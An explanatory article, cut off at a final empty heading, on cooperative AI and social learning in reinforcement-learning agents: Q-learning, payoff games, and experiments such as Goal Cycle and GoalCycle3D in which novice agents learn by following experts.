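# Cooperative AI and social learning: how artificial agents learn to help, teach and coordinate

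## What social skills demand of a learning agent

Cooperative AI is the study of how artificial agents can work with one another and with people. An agent is any system that observes a situation and chooses actions, from a small neural network that steers a figure through a maze to a language model that writes and runs code. People routinely copy a colleague who knows the job, show a newcomer how to do it, hold doors for each other and split chores. Artificial agents increasingly share work too, but being good at a task does not give them these social skills. *CooperBench* (January 2026), a test of agents that write software, found that agents working together did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload. Coding agents have improved a great deal since, so the size of that gap is out of date, but the comparison remains useful because it holds the work constant and varies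 only the number of agents sharing it.

### Learning from reward

Many experiments on social skill use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error and becomes more likely to repeat actions that are followed by more reward. For example, a delivery robot in an office corridor receives an observation at each step, perhaps a camera picture of the few metres ahead, and chooses one of five actions: move forward, move back, turn left, turn right or drop the parcel. Dropping the parcel at the correct door earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The robot's policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns its observations into actions. As Murphy explains in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey, the agent also keeps an internal state, which it updates with each new observation and uses to pick its next action. This state serves as memory, without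 which the robot would forget a room number as soon as the sign left its view.

The robot tries to maximize its return, the sum of all the rewards it will collect. Researchers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ at 0.9, a delivery on the fifth move is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and a delivery on the tenth is worth about 0.39. A policy that goes straight to the door therefore earns a higher return than one that wanders.

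Most moves earn nothing, so the robot needs some way to tell a good early move from a bad one. A classic method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, give the update that the agent makes after every move:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

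Here α sets how fast the robot learns, s′ is the state it reaches, and the maximum is over the actions it can take there. Suppose α is 0.5 and every estimate starts at zero. The first successful delivery raises the estimate for the final drop to 0.5. On the second trip, the estimate for the move just before the drop rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, although that move has never brought a reward. Over many trips, value spreads back along the corridor to the starting point.

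No term in the formula refers to anyone else. If the robot starts holding doors for a colleague, either doing so has led to more reward for the robot or its designers have added something else.

### When the others are learning too

Learning becomes harder when a second robot in the corridor is learning by the same method. At first the second robot keeps to the left wall, so the first learns to pass on the right. Then the second finds a quicker route along the right, and the first robot's estimates are out of date. Each agent experiences the other agents' improvement as a change in the world, which Du and colleagues call non-stationarity. Treating all the robots as a single agent avoids this problem, but the number of joint actions then grows exponentially with the number of robots. With five actions each, two robots have 25 combinations, four have 625 and ten have almost ten million. Non-stationarity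 may also be useful. Du and colleagues relay an argument that a growing population can push agents out of mediocre habits in which they would otherwise have settled.

Each robot also sees only part of its world, a condition known as partial observability. A lone robot therefore needs more trial and error to learn reliably what its actions do. When a second robot is present, the hidden part of the world also includes what that robot has seen. If the second robot goes to a door and turns back, the door may well be locked, and a robot that can infer this avoids an unnecessary trip.

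Goals are harder to observe than physical objects such as doors. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with two researchers, Row and Column, who each choose between problem C and problem D. Each cell of the payoff table lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column works on C | Column works on D |
|---|---|---|
| Row works on C | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
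| Row works on D | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Column does better choosing C whatever Row does, while Row mostly wants to match Column's choice. If Row knows Column's preferences, both choose C and each gets 1. Otherwise, Row has to guess the probability p that Column will choose C. Row's expected payoff is then p − 0.1(1 − p) from C and 1 − p from D, so Row should choose C only when p exceeds about 0.52. If Row thinks the odds are even, it chooses D while Column chooses C, and Row gets 0. Row loses out because it doesn't know Column's preferences, not because their interests conflict.

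### What the reward asks for

How much conflict there is depends on how the designers hand out reward, and different arrangements call for different skills.

Under a shared reward, both robots receive 1 whenever either delivers a parcel. Neither has a reason to mislead the other, but they need to coordinate by staying out of each other's way and, in longer tasks, settling into roles such as fetching and delivering. If one robot delivers while the other blocks a doorway, both receive 1, so both the delivering and the blocking become more likely. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), a textbook, lists it among the field's standard challenges, along with non-stationarity, the choice between several stable outcomes and the growth in the number of agents.

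Rewards can also be separate but compatible. Each robot is rewarded only for its own parcels, and the corridor is wide enough that neither gets in the other's way. Social learning is useful here, since a new robot can follow an experienced one to the mail room, but the experienced robot has no reason to wait for it. Designers who want the robots to teach or help each other have to connect the rewards somehow. In one version that Du and colleagues describe, the agents keep private reward functions but work towards the highest average reward across the group.

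If the robots share one charging point, their rewards usually conflict only in part: each benefits from charging first, but a collision hurts both. In situations like this, agents need to bargain, judge whom to trust and make promises they will keep. Individual rewards are easier to learn from than a shared one, but the agents can get stuck in outcomes that are bad for everyone. This happens especially in social dilemmas, where each agent gains by defecting but all are worse off if all defect than if all cooperate.

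Agents have nothing to cooperate about only when their interests are exactly opposed, as in chess. Such cases are rare. Dafoe and colleagues cite a catalogue of the 144 distinct games in which two players each have two options and rank the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority of these games contain some common interest. Machine learning nevertheless built its reputation on backgammon, chess, Go and two-player poker, which are all games of pure conflict. In a rough keyword count, Dafoe and colleagues found that 10 to 15 percent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 percent in economics papers.

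### Four skills, told apart by behaviour

Words such as "teaching" and "helping" suggest intentions, which nobody can identify in a neural network with much confidence. Animal behaviour researchers faced the same problem long ago, and some of their definitions use criteria an observer can check.

Social learning is the broadest of the terms. *Predator or provider?*, a study of how wild animals respond to people, uses a standard definition: learning made easier by observing another individual, or by interacting with it or its products. A visitor to an unfamiliar canteen who watches where the regulars return their trays is learning socially, although the regulars do nothing differently and may not notice. *Learning from others is good, with others is better* divides human social learning into observing, imitating, and interactive learning, in which signals pass in both directions. An experimenter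 can test for social learning in an agent by removing the other individual and checking whether the learner does worse.

*Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* gives the definition of teaching that the biologists Caro and Hauser proposed in 1992, which has three conditions. A knowledgeable individual changes its behaviour only when a naive one is present. It is worse off for doing so, or at least gains nothing immediately. The naive individual learns faster than it otherwise would, or learns something it would never have learned alone. A driver who changes gear slowly and explains it aloud when her daughter is in the passenger seat meets all three conditions. So do adult meerkats, which give their young dead prey at first and disabled prey later. Brandl, Mace and Heyes note in *The cultural evolution of teaching* (2023) that many psychologists require an intention to teach. These psychologists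 therefore count failed attempts as teaching, which the biologists' definition excludes.

The biologists' version is easier to apply to artificial agents, with one complication. Researchers often reward an artificial teacher for its student's progress, so the teacher gains from teaching. The condition about cost makes sense only if it refers to the task, where the experienced robot delivers fewer parcels of its own while it shows the way. The reward also comes late, because nobody can judge a lesson until the student has learned from it. Dafoe and colleagues identify this delay as a particular challenge in training teachers.

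Helping advances another agent's goal. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* describes it as an act that immediately disadvantages the actor and benefits only the recipient. Many experiments test it with a goal that the recipient could not reach alone. *Young Children’s Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent’s Utility* also counts clearing an obstacle from someone's shortest path as helping, even if a longer path was open. This wider view suits artificial agents because an experimenter can count the steps saved.

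*Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007) tested whether helpers respond to what the recipient is trying to do. In one experiment, an adult was writing a letter when a second adult snatched the pen and put it out of the writer's reach but within reach of an 18-month-old child. Children handed the pen back more often when the writer was reaching for it, and offering them a toy in exchange made no difference. In another experiment, a chimpanzee could release a chain that held a door shut. It did so more often when a second chimpanzee was trying to get through that door than when the second one wanted food behind a different door. Varying the recipient's apparent goal separates helping from a mere habit of passing pens or pulling chains. Teaching, unlike helping, leaves the recipient able to do more than before, so testing the recipient alone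 the next day would separate the two.

Coordination means choosing actions that fit together. It doesn't require one agent to know more than the other or to give anything up. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Either rule, called a convention, works equally well as long as everyone follows it. Competent agents can therefore still fail to coordinate. Drivers with excellent records at home may crash only when they meet drivers from a country that follows the other rule.

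### The Cooperative AI programme

Researchers studied these questions for decades under headings such as multi-agent systems, game theory and human-machine interaction. In December 2020, Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed treating this work as one field. They defined cooperation as agents finding ways to improve their joint welfare, whether the agents are people, machines or organisations. Taking the agents' preferences as given, they focused on the "horizontal" problem of cooperation between parties whose interests all count. They left most of the "vertical" problem, matching a machine's preferences to its owner's, to AI alignment research.

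One framework sorts these skills into four capabilities, with self-driving cars as a running example. *Understanding* means taking into account the consequences of actions, the likely behaviour of others, and the beliefs and preferences behind that behaviour. A car needs to predict whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car. The definition deliberately doesn't require a particular mechanism, so a policy that training has adapted to other agents counts, even if it contains no explicit model of anyone's mind.

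Agents that understand the payoffs can still fail to coordinate when several outcomes are stable. In the game Stag Hunt, two hunters who both go for the stag get 1 each, a hunter who goes for it alone loses 1.2, and a hunter who goes for hare gets 0 whatever the other does. Both may know this and still hunt hare, because each doubts that the other will hunt the stag. *Communication* can help. If one says "stag" and the other believes it, both do best by hunting the stag. Communication requires common ground. For example, a self-driving car has to recognise that a police officer's wave gives it permission to cross a junction.

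Communication is less effective when interests conflict. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head for each other, and each wants the other to swerve but can pretend not to have heard. *Commitment* is the ability to make a threat or promise that others can rely on. If one driver visibly cannot swerve, the other's only sensible move is to do so. A more useful commitment is for a car to bind itself to keep moving across the lanes, because other drivers will then let it in. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies commitment between language-model agents in a game that combines bargaining with navigation towards a goal. The agents negotiated their own contracts, some in formal terms that compile to code and others in ordinary language that someone has to interpret. These contracts could produce better cooperative outcomes than regular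 trading.

*Institutions*, the last of the four, are the rules under which agents interact. They range from conventions, to norms that a group enforces with informal sanctions, to formal law. Congestion charges, for example, change what each driver gains by setting out at rush hour, whereas the other three capabilities mostly help drivers cope with the situation they are already in.

The paper was an agenda that identified problems without claiming to have solved them. It also warned that agents skilled at cooperation can harm those outside the group. By 2026 the emphasis had shifted towards language models and large populations of agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026) lists talks on evaluating several agents together, detecting collusion between them and explaining why language-model agents sometimes fail to cooperate. The foundation's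 *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) invites work on the risks that arise when many different actors deploy agents that interact.

Only experiments can establish whether an agent has the social skills the agenda names, and a high score in training is weak evidence because an agent may earn it while ignoring its partner. Agents that learned together may also depend on conventions that strangers don't share. Du and colleagues count cooperation with strangers among the main unsolved challenges, whether or not the agents' interests agree. An experiment on social skill therefore has to show what the researchers rewarded, what else they had to supply before the behaviour appeared, and whether the skill carried over to new partners and tasks.

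## Learning by watching an expert that pursues its own reward

A novice that shares its world with an expert has a chance to learn from it, but ordinary reinforcement learning may not be enough for the novice to do so. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) built a small game in which watching an expert should help. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still learned nothing from the experts around them. Novices began to benefit only after the researchers added a second training objective.

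### The Goal Cycle game

Goal Cycle takes place on a grid of 13 by 13 tiles, with three goal tiles and some obstacles that change position in every episode, or round of play. The goals look identical, but there is only one correct order for visiting them. An agent earns 1 point for the first goal it reaches, whichever that is, and 1 for each later goal it reaches in the correct order. It loses 1.5 points for reaching a wrong goal. It can keep repeating the cycle until time runs out. The agent sees a patch of 7 by 7 tiles and can turn left, turn right or move forward.

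After an agent reaches its first goal, one of the other two comes next, and nothing on the screen shows which. A blind guess earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25 on average, so an agent that keeps guessing does worse than one that stops with its reward of 1. Guessing would still benefit an agent that remembered the result, because either outcome reveals the order, and each later goal then earns 1. Beginners haven't learned to use that information. They mostly experience the penalties and learn to avoid goals after the first.

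The researchers needed experts that could play the full game, so they trained them with a lower penalty for mistakes and then raised it. In one training run, the penalty started at 0.5, where a blind guess earns +0.25 on average, and rose to 1, where a blind guess earns zero on average. The agent could therefore learn the whole routine while the penalty was still low.

A novice then trained alongside two experts. Each agent collected only its own reward, and agents could walk through one another, so the novice's presence didn't affect the experts' rewards and they had no reason to teach it.

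Goal Cycle uses colour to show which agents are succeeding. This imitates the cues behind prestige bias, the tendency of people and other animals to prefer learning from individuals who seem successful. Each agent has a running score c, which shrinks by 1 percent at every step, grows by any reward and drops to zero after a penalty. The agent's colour is a mixture of red and blue, with a blue share of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶜ). Three correct goals in quick succession turn an agent about 95 percent blue, and one mistake returns it to an even mixture. A novice can therefore see which agents have recently done well, but it has to discover for itself that blue means success.

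### Why a demonstration leaves no trace

Ndousse and colleagues use a simpler task to explain why ordinary agents fail. A novice must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal behind it, and is rewarded only for reaching the goal. The novice watches an expert open the door, but runs out of time before it can reach the goal.

Many agents learn by the policy gradient, which adjusts the policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action as Q-learning does. After an episode, the agent changes its network's weights θ in the direction

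∇J(θ) = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) Rₜ

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step t, and Rₜ is the return from that step onwards. Each gradient term points towards weights that would make the action more likely, and Rₜ sets how far to move. If the episode brought no reward, every Rₜ is 0 and the whole sum is 0. The weights stay as they were, just as if the expert had never opened the door.

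Q-learning does little better. An untrained network starts with small random estimates, which for a while provide some training signal for connecting one state with the next. If the agent never receives a reward, training gradually pushes all these estimates to zero. The target for the open door is then 0 + γ × 0 = 0, and the network can output zero everywhere without distinguishing an open door from a closed one.

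The novice also cannot simply copy the expert's choices, because it never receives the expert's actions or observations. It sees the expert only as a coloured shape moving through its view.

In Goal Cycle the first goal a novice reaches always gives a reward, so novices do learn something. But Rₜ counts only rewards that come after step t, so once a novice has reached its first goal and stopped, all its later returns are zero. That is when it would have to learn from the experts' route. A novice that happened to follow an expert across two goals would earn a reward and learn from it, but in this game that evidently happened too rarely or was too heavily outweighed by penalties.

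### Predicting the next observation

The researchers' remedy was an auxiliary loss, an extra training objective that doesn't depend on reward. They added layers to the novice's network that take its encoding of the current observation sₜ, together with its chosen action, and predict the next observation ŝₜ₊₁. The loss is the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual pictures:

L = (1/T) Σₜ |sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁|

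If an expert heads for the left-hand goal when the network predicted that it would stay put, the predicted picture differs from the actual one. Training on this error changes the weights even when the novice has received no reward. The prediction layers share their lower layers, including the memory, with the policy, so the novice can use what the network learns about the experts' movements when it chooses its own next move.

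This loss neither identifies which pixels belong to other agents nor rewards copying. Reward still determines whether the novice follows an expert, so a novice that loses points by following a poor guide can learn to stop.

All the reinforcement learners used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm. The researchers repeated the training with five random seeds, which vary the network's starting weights and the layouts used. One comparison replaced the prediction loss with a reconstruction loss, which trains the network to reconstruct the current observation and so requires no knowledge of what happens next. Another used imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy the experts' actions from records of what they saw and did.

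| Novice | Result |
|---|---|
| Alone, with the prediction loss | Every seed stopped after one goal, for a return of at most 1 |
| With experts, no extra loss | Every seed stopped after one goal |
| With experts, reconstruction loss | Better than with no extra loss |
| With experts, prediction loss | Best overall, and most seeds beat the experts |
| Imitation learning | Most prediction-loss seeds did better |

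The first two rows show that neither the experts nor the prediction loss was enough alone. The advantage of prediction over reconstruction is less certain. The main text ranks prediction higher, but according to a caption in the same paper, four of the five reconstruction seeds beat the experts. Results also varied sharply between seeds. Some novices reached expert level and others failed to learn at all, so few agents performed close to the five-run average.

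### Letting the expert pay for exploration

Novices could beat their experts because they learned a different strategy. At the start of an episode, even an expert didn't know the order of the goals and had to guess. The successful novices watched an expert try the goals and followed once the order was clear. An expert's guess earned −0.25 on average, while a novice's informed move earned 1, minus whatever it lost by waiting. Imitation learning couldn't produce this strategy because the experts it copied never waited.

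The strategy depends on mistakes being penalized. When the researchers removed the penalty, a blind guess was worth +0.5, and the agents learned to explore for themselves instead of relying on the experts. The experts' skill also mattered. Novices that trained with imperfect experts still did better than agents trained alone, but they outperformed their experts in only one seed in five.

Waiting for others also works only while somebody else explores. In *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, Ha and Jeong (2022) trained 100 agents that couldn't rely on others to explore, because they all used the same policy. The agents searched for good solutions to an abstract puzzle, and at each step every agent saw the solutions and payoffs of three others. The policy began at random, then copied the most common solution and later the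 best one. Eventually it copied the best neighbour only when that neighbour was doing better than the agent itself, and otherwise searched at random. If every agent had only copied, the population would have run out of new solutions. A single Goal Cycle novice among trained experts doesn't face this pressure to explore.

### Following experts into unfamiliar places

Ndousse and colleagues then moved agents trained on three goals into new settings, without further training but with experts that knew the new task. One setting had four goals, which can form six different cycles. A blind guess after the first goal earns an average of 1/3 − 2/3 × 1.5, or about −0.67, so exploring alone loses even more reward than with three goals. The other two settings, Four Rooms and Maze, were larger grids of 17 by 17 and 19 by 19 tiles, where walls hid a single goal.

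Agents trained alone did poorly in all three, even though experts were now present. The imitation learners did worse than the original three-goal experts every time. Those experts repeatedly took penalties in the four-goal game and performed poorly in the maze, and the social learners beat them in both. When two randomly moving agents accompanied the experts in another maze test, the social learners still did better than the comparison agents.

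These results don't show that the social learners had become good at mazes, because an agent that had learned only to find and follow a successful-looking agent would also do well in all three settings. This ability is still useful, since it carries over to tasks where the agent's own knowledge doesn't, but it requires a competent agent to follow and some sign of who is competent. The paper acknowledges that it assumed visible prestige cues and tested only navigation, with experts that wanted the same thing as the novice.

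### Does social learning need an extra loss?

Two years earlier, Borsa, Heess and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, had reported that plain reinforcement learning could be enough for an agent to learn from watching another. Their learner shared a set of rooms with a "teacher" that went about its own task. The goal lay in one of eight corners, and only the teacher knew which. The learner was rewarded for reaching the goal and had no auxiliary loss. With training, it learned to stay close to the teacher and follow it to the goal, and it could do the same in a nine-room layout it had never seen. When the learner could see the whole map, including the goal, the teacher made no difference.

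Ndousse and colleagues attribute this success to the teacher's private information, which their own experts lacked. That explanation fits the corner task but not another of Borsa and colleagues' experiments, in which two fruits looked the same to both agents, but one was worth 1 and the other −0.1. The teacher had to guess too, but it briefly changed colour after eating, and the colour showed whether it had chosen well. A learner with memory eventually stopped guessing, waited for the teacher to eat and then went straight for the good fruit. This is much the same strategy as in Goal Cycle, and it emerged without a prediction loss or a teacher with private information.

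The payoffs suggest why. A blind guess between the fruits earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = +0.45 on average, so a beginner is rewarded often. The policy gradient can then strengthen whatever the learner did before those rewards, including waiting for the teacher. In the corner task, choosing the wrong corner only wastes time, and a beginner that happens to move with the teacher tends to arrive sooner. In Goal Cycle, a blind guess earns −0.25 on average, and beginners stop trying before they can discover that following the expert earns reward. This explanation is an inference, because the experiments also differ in their algorithms and in how much the learner could see.

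In *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) describe social learning as "a particular manifestation of generic learning dynamics in social settings", an idea they draw from the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. They cite all three of these experiments in support, while noting that Ndousse and colleagues added a loss. Goal Cycle supports the claim that social learning doesn't require a specifically social mechanism, since the same prediction loss could help an agent learn about falling rocks. But the plain agents did not benefit from the experts around them throughout training, so generic learning with an expert nearby is not always enough.

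*Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) poses a more direct challenge. Its agents learned socially without any additional loss in Goal Sequence, a game adapted from Goal Cycle that gives a reward of 1 for the correct next goal and a penalty of 1 for a wrong one. The game was easier to learn in other ways too. In one version, the novices trained with an oracle that could see the full state of the game, so the demonstrator again had information the novices lacked. In the other, each generation trained beside the previous one without an oracle, but the order of the goals stayed the same throughout training, so an agent could learn it once instead of working it out again in every episode, as in Goal Cycle.

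Plain reinforcement learning therefore seems to be enough when a beginner earns some reward on its own and would earn more by attending to the other agent. The other agent's behaviour also has to be easy to observe and use. Ha and Jeong gave their agents the neighbours' solutions, payoffs and rankings directly as inputs and rewarded every step. Without the rankings, the agents needed far more training to reach the final strategy.

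An auxiliary loss can supply a learning signal when reward doesn't, but it can't help if the learner can't see the expert or has little to learn from it. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025) tried a version of the loss, which Jaques had also worked on in its original form. They used Multi-Agent Craftax, a survival game in which agents gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. Agents that could not see the experts completed an average of 15.44 achievements per episode. Those that could see them completed 14.44 without the loss and 15.44 with it. These differences are within the margin of error.

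The agents may have spent too little time in view of each other, according to the paper. Rewarding them for staying close kept them together but lowered their scores, probably because they explored less and gathered fewer materials. There was also very little to gain, because the experts averaged only 15.84. In Goal Cycle, by contrast, an agent on its own never got past the first goal.

### Dependence on experts

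An agent that learns to follow experts may never learn the task itself. Ndousse and colleagues periodically tested one of their successful novices alone during training. At first it could solve the three-goal game without experts. After about 500,000 episodes it had come to rely on them, and its score rose when they were present but fell when it was alone. It no longer explored without anyone to follow, a cautious response to a game in which guesses lose points.

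From that point the researchers trained a copy of the agent on a mixture of 75 percent solo episodes and 25 percent episodes with experts. In both the three-goal and the four-goal game, the copy kept its ability to play alone and still followed experts when they were present. Playing alone, it beat agents that had only trained alone, because those had never discovered what to do after the first goal. The copy had learned this with the experts' help and kept the skill through solo practice. The evidence comes from a single agent, and the researchers did not explore other mixtures in any depth.

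Borsa and colleagues met the same problem. Without its teacher, their learner went only for goals it could already see and otherwise waited in its starting room, although it had followed the teacher through the same rooms many times. They fixed this by hiding the teacher with a probability that rose in steps from 0.25 to 1, until the learner could manage alone. Cook and colleagues likewise gradually removed demonstrators during training. They also found that demonstrators can be too good. When the task was to guess a sequence of digits, agents trained with very accurate oracles later improved less from one generation to the next, which the researchers attributed to relying too heavily on others. Agents trained with oracles that were too random didn't learn to use other agents at all.

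How well a learner does after the expert leaves also depends on what it has learned. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, simulated learners with a built-in tendency to move towards an expert. The learners spent ten episodes with the expert and then ten without it. One kind learned only how valuable each action was. After the expert left, it did worse than a similar learner that had always been alone, because its values were reliable along the expert's routes but poor everywhere else. Another kind also learned a map of where each move led. It kept improving after the expert left because it could use the map to plan its own routes.

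## Remembering a demonstration after the demonstrator has gone

The Goal Cycle novices could follow an expert into an unfamiliar maze, but they needed the expert in view. A person who has followed a colleague to the canteen once can usually find it alone the next day. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at DeepMind set out to train an agent that could similarly watch a route through an unfamiliar place and repeat it after the guide had left. They published a revised account in Nature Communications as *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023).

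Training gives this agent a general ability to copy. Its weights then stay fixed, so it can store a new route only in its memory. The researchers call the result cultural transmission, meaning that knowledge passes from one individual to another and stays there.

### A game with two right answers

GoalCycle3D moves the earlier game into a simulated physical world with bumpy ground and obstacles that the agent must jump over or walk around. The agent senses its surroundings with 196 simulated laser beams and moves continuously instead of tile by tile. There are at least four goals, and the agent loses 1 point for reaching a wrong one.

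The reverse of every correct order is also rewarded. If red, blue, green, yellow is correct, then so is yellow, green, blue, red. The chance of picking a rewarded order at random is 2/(n − 1)! for n goals, which is 1 in 3 with four goals and 1 in 12 with five. The expert is usually a scripted bot that knows the order and follows it whether or not the learner is watching.

### Measuring what the demonstration added

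A high score doesn't show that an agent learned from the expert, since it might have managed alone. The researchers therefore run each task three times: with the expert present throughout, with the expert present for the first half only, and with no expert. They compare the agent's three scores with the expert's own score, E:

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

CT stands for cultural transmission. Suppose the expert scores 20.

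| Agent | A_full | A_half | A_solo | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: ignores the expert | 18 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Pure follower: stops when the expert leaves | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Ideal learner: follows, then repeats the route | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Clumsy follower with a fair memory | 16 | 14 | 0 | 0.75 |

The independent agent plays well but has a CT of 0, because CT measures only what the expert contributed. The clumsy follower earns 8 points in the first half and 6 more alone, yet its CT is the same as that of an agent that remembers none of the route. Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and test recall separately.

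### What the agent needed

The researchers removed parts of their method one at a time to find out which ones mattered, training each version from ten random seeds.

Without an expert, the agent explored too haphazardly to work out the order. It learned to avoid the goals and scored zero. It also scored zero with an expert present when the researchers replaced its memory layer with one of equal size that carried nothing over from step to step.

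An agent with both still had to be trained to notice the expert. The researchers added an auxiliary loss that trains the network to predict the other player's current position relative to the agent. The loss in Goal Cycle trained the agent to predict the whole next image, but in a detailed physical simulation the image changes very little in one step. A separate sensor supplies the correct position during training, but the policy never receives its output and the finished agent doesn't need it. Agents trained without this loss ignored the expert and scored zero. In agents trained with it, the researchers found a few memory units whose activity showed whether the expert was present, but they found none in an agent trained without it.

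These three ingredients produce an agent that follows the expert. To get one that also remembers the route, the researchers added expert dropout, which makes the expert vanish and reappear at random during an episode. At one setting, the chance of a switch was 1 in 90 at each step, or about 20 switches in an episode of 1,800 steps. An agent that can only follow earns nothing while the expert is away, so remembering the route brings extra reward. Ndousse and colleagues had varied the expert's presence only from one episode to the next, which doesn't reward remembering a route the agent has just seen. Agents whose expert never left scored higher early in training, but they couldn't continue alone.

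The last ingredient, adjusting task difficulty to the learner, mattered in large worlds with many obstacles. Agents trained at the hardest settings from the start barely learned, and agents trained on a random mixture of easy and hard worlds reached about half the CT of those whose tasks grew harder as they improved.

A score of zero shows that an ingredient was necessary in this game with this learning algorithm. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest that the position loss might be unnecessary in a simpler world or with a more powerful algorithm. They also note that copying can appear without adaptive difficulty, which maintains copying as the tasks expand.

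### Outgrowing the expert

When the researchers fixed the task as a four-goal game in a small, flat world, training went through four phases. At first the agent learned to move around but hardly scored. Then it learned to follow the bot, and CT rose to 0.75. Next it began to remember the route while the bot was away, and CT approached 1. Finally CT fell back towards 0 while the score kept rising, because the agent no longer needed the bot. It tried goals, worked out the order from the rewards, and then ran the cycle more efficiently than the bot, which always walked through the centre of each goal although touching the edge was enough.

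Agents that had never had an expert to follow did not learn to experiment like this. Following an expert had apparently given the other agent enough experience of successful cycles for reinforcement learning to improve on them.

The researchers nevertheless prevented the final phase, because they wanted an agent that copies reliably. In one experiment they raised the maximum width of the world by a metre whenever CT passed 0.8, up to 37 metres, and CT then stayed above 0.7 for the rest of training. They argue that the expert must always know something the learner would struggle to find out. In a small world that never changes, the agent eventually learns to find the order itself, but new and larger worlds keep the demonstration useful.

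The best agent trained for more than 300 hours with seven adjustable settings, including the density of obstacles, the speed of the bot and how often the bot came and went. The system widened the range of a setting when CT at its edge exceeded 0.85 and narrowed it when CT fell below 0.75. Difficulty therefore depended on how much the agent gained from the expert, not on how well it played. This suits a project that aims at copying, but researchers who want agents to surpass their experts would have to allow the final phase.

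### Why something has to be hidden

The 2022 version extends the point about the expert's knowledge to an extreme case. It argues that an agent cannot learn this skill from reward in a setting that is both fully observed and tabular, provided the expert doesn't affect the learner's rewards. In a fully observed setting, the agent sees everything its reward depends on, which here would include the correct order. In a tabular setting, it keeps a separate value for each action in each state, as in the Q-learning example of the delivery robot, so nothing it learns in one state changes its estimates in another.

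Suppose two states are identical except that the expert is walking towards the blue goal in one and standing still in the other. If the sign on the wall shows that blue comes next, going to blue earns the same reward in both. The agent's estimates for the two states end up equal, and the expert's movements don't affect what it should do. Borsa and colleagues found this when their learner could see the whole map.

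Unlike this setting, GoalCycle3D hides the order, which should be enough to make the expert worth watching. Its agents also use a neural network instead of a table. This matters because a table has no entries for a world the agent has never visited, while a network treats similar states alike.

### Copying, or just being active in company

An agent could have a high CT without copying the expert. It might become bolder whenever another player is around, try more goals, and discover the order on its own. Animal behaviour researchers test for copying with a method that Dawson and Foss introduced in 1965 with budgerigars. The task has two equally good solutions, and each animal sees only one of them. If the animals mostly use the solution they saw, they are probably copying.

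In GoalCycle3D, the two solutions are the two directions of the cycle. Bhoopchand and colleagues ran 1,000 trials, and every correct cycle the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown. If the expert's presence had only made the agent more active, the agent would have gone the other way about half the time.

The researchers also had the bot demonstrate a wrong route. The agent followed the bot and then repeated the route after the bot had gone, even though its network receives each penalty as an input. This is further evidence of copying, but it also shows that the agent doesn't check whether what it copies is any good. It had trained only with nearly perfect experts, so it had no chance to learn when to stop following one. The researchers call this objective misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps pursuing a goal that worked in training in a situation where it no longer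 fits. They propose training with a mixture of experts, including noisy ones and ones whose goals differ from the learner's, but they didn't try it.

The tests also don't show exactly what the agent remembers. It may have memorised a path across the ground or the order of the colours. Moving the goals when the expert leaves would distinguish between the two.

### How far the memory reached

For the main evaluation, a team member recorded demonstrations in worlds kept out of training. In empty worlds with four goals, the best agent reached a CT of 0.85, even though it had trained only on games with five. Its CT was lower with five goals.

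To test recall, Bhoopchand and colleagues ran ten consecutive trials of 900 steps each, with the expert present only for the first. The agent kept scoring well for several trials after that, although its training episodes had been only as long as two trials. An agent trained without expert dropout failed as soon as the expert left.

In the largest and roughest worlds, which were beyond the range of training, the agent could still follow the expert but could not remember the route once the expert had gone. World size had the clearest effect, probably because a full demonstration takes longer in a larger world and the agent has more to retain. The agent could also follow complicated six-goal routes that cross themselves several times, but could not reliably repeat them. Although it had met no such noise in training, it could still recall the route when up to 30 percent of the expert's movement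 was noise, and could follow at 50 percent.

All of this evidence comes from navigation with a reliable expert, and one person gave all the human demonstrations. Bhoopchand and colleagues give "a qualified 'no'" when they consider whether the same method would work elsewhere. They think it could extend to other tasks built on a repeated sequence of choices, such as cooking. But it assumes that the learner can see the expert, that a first reward is easy to find, that episodes are short, and that no mistake is irreversible.

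### From one generation to the next

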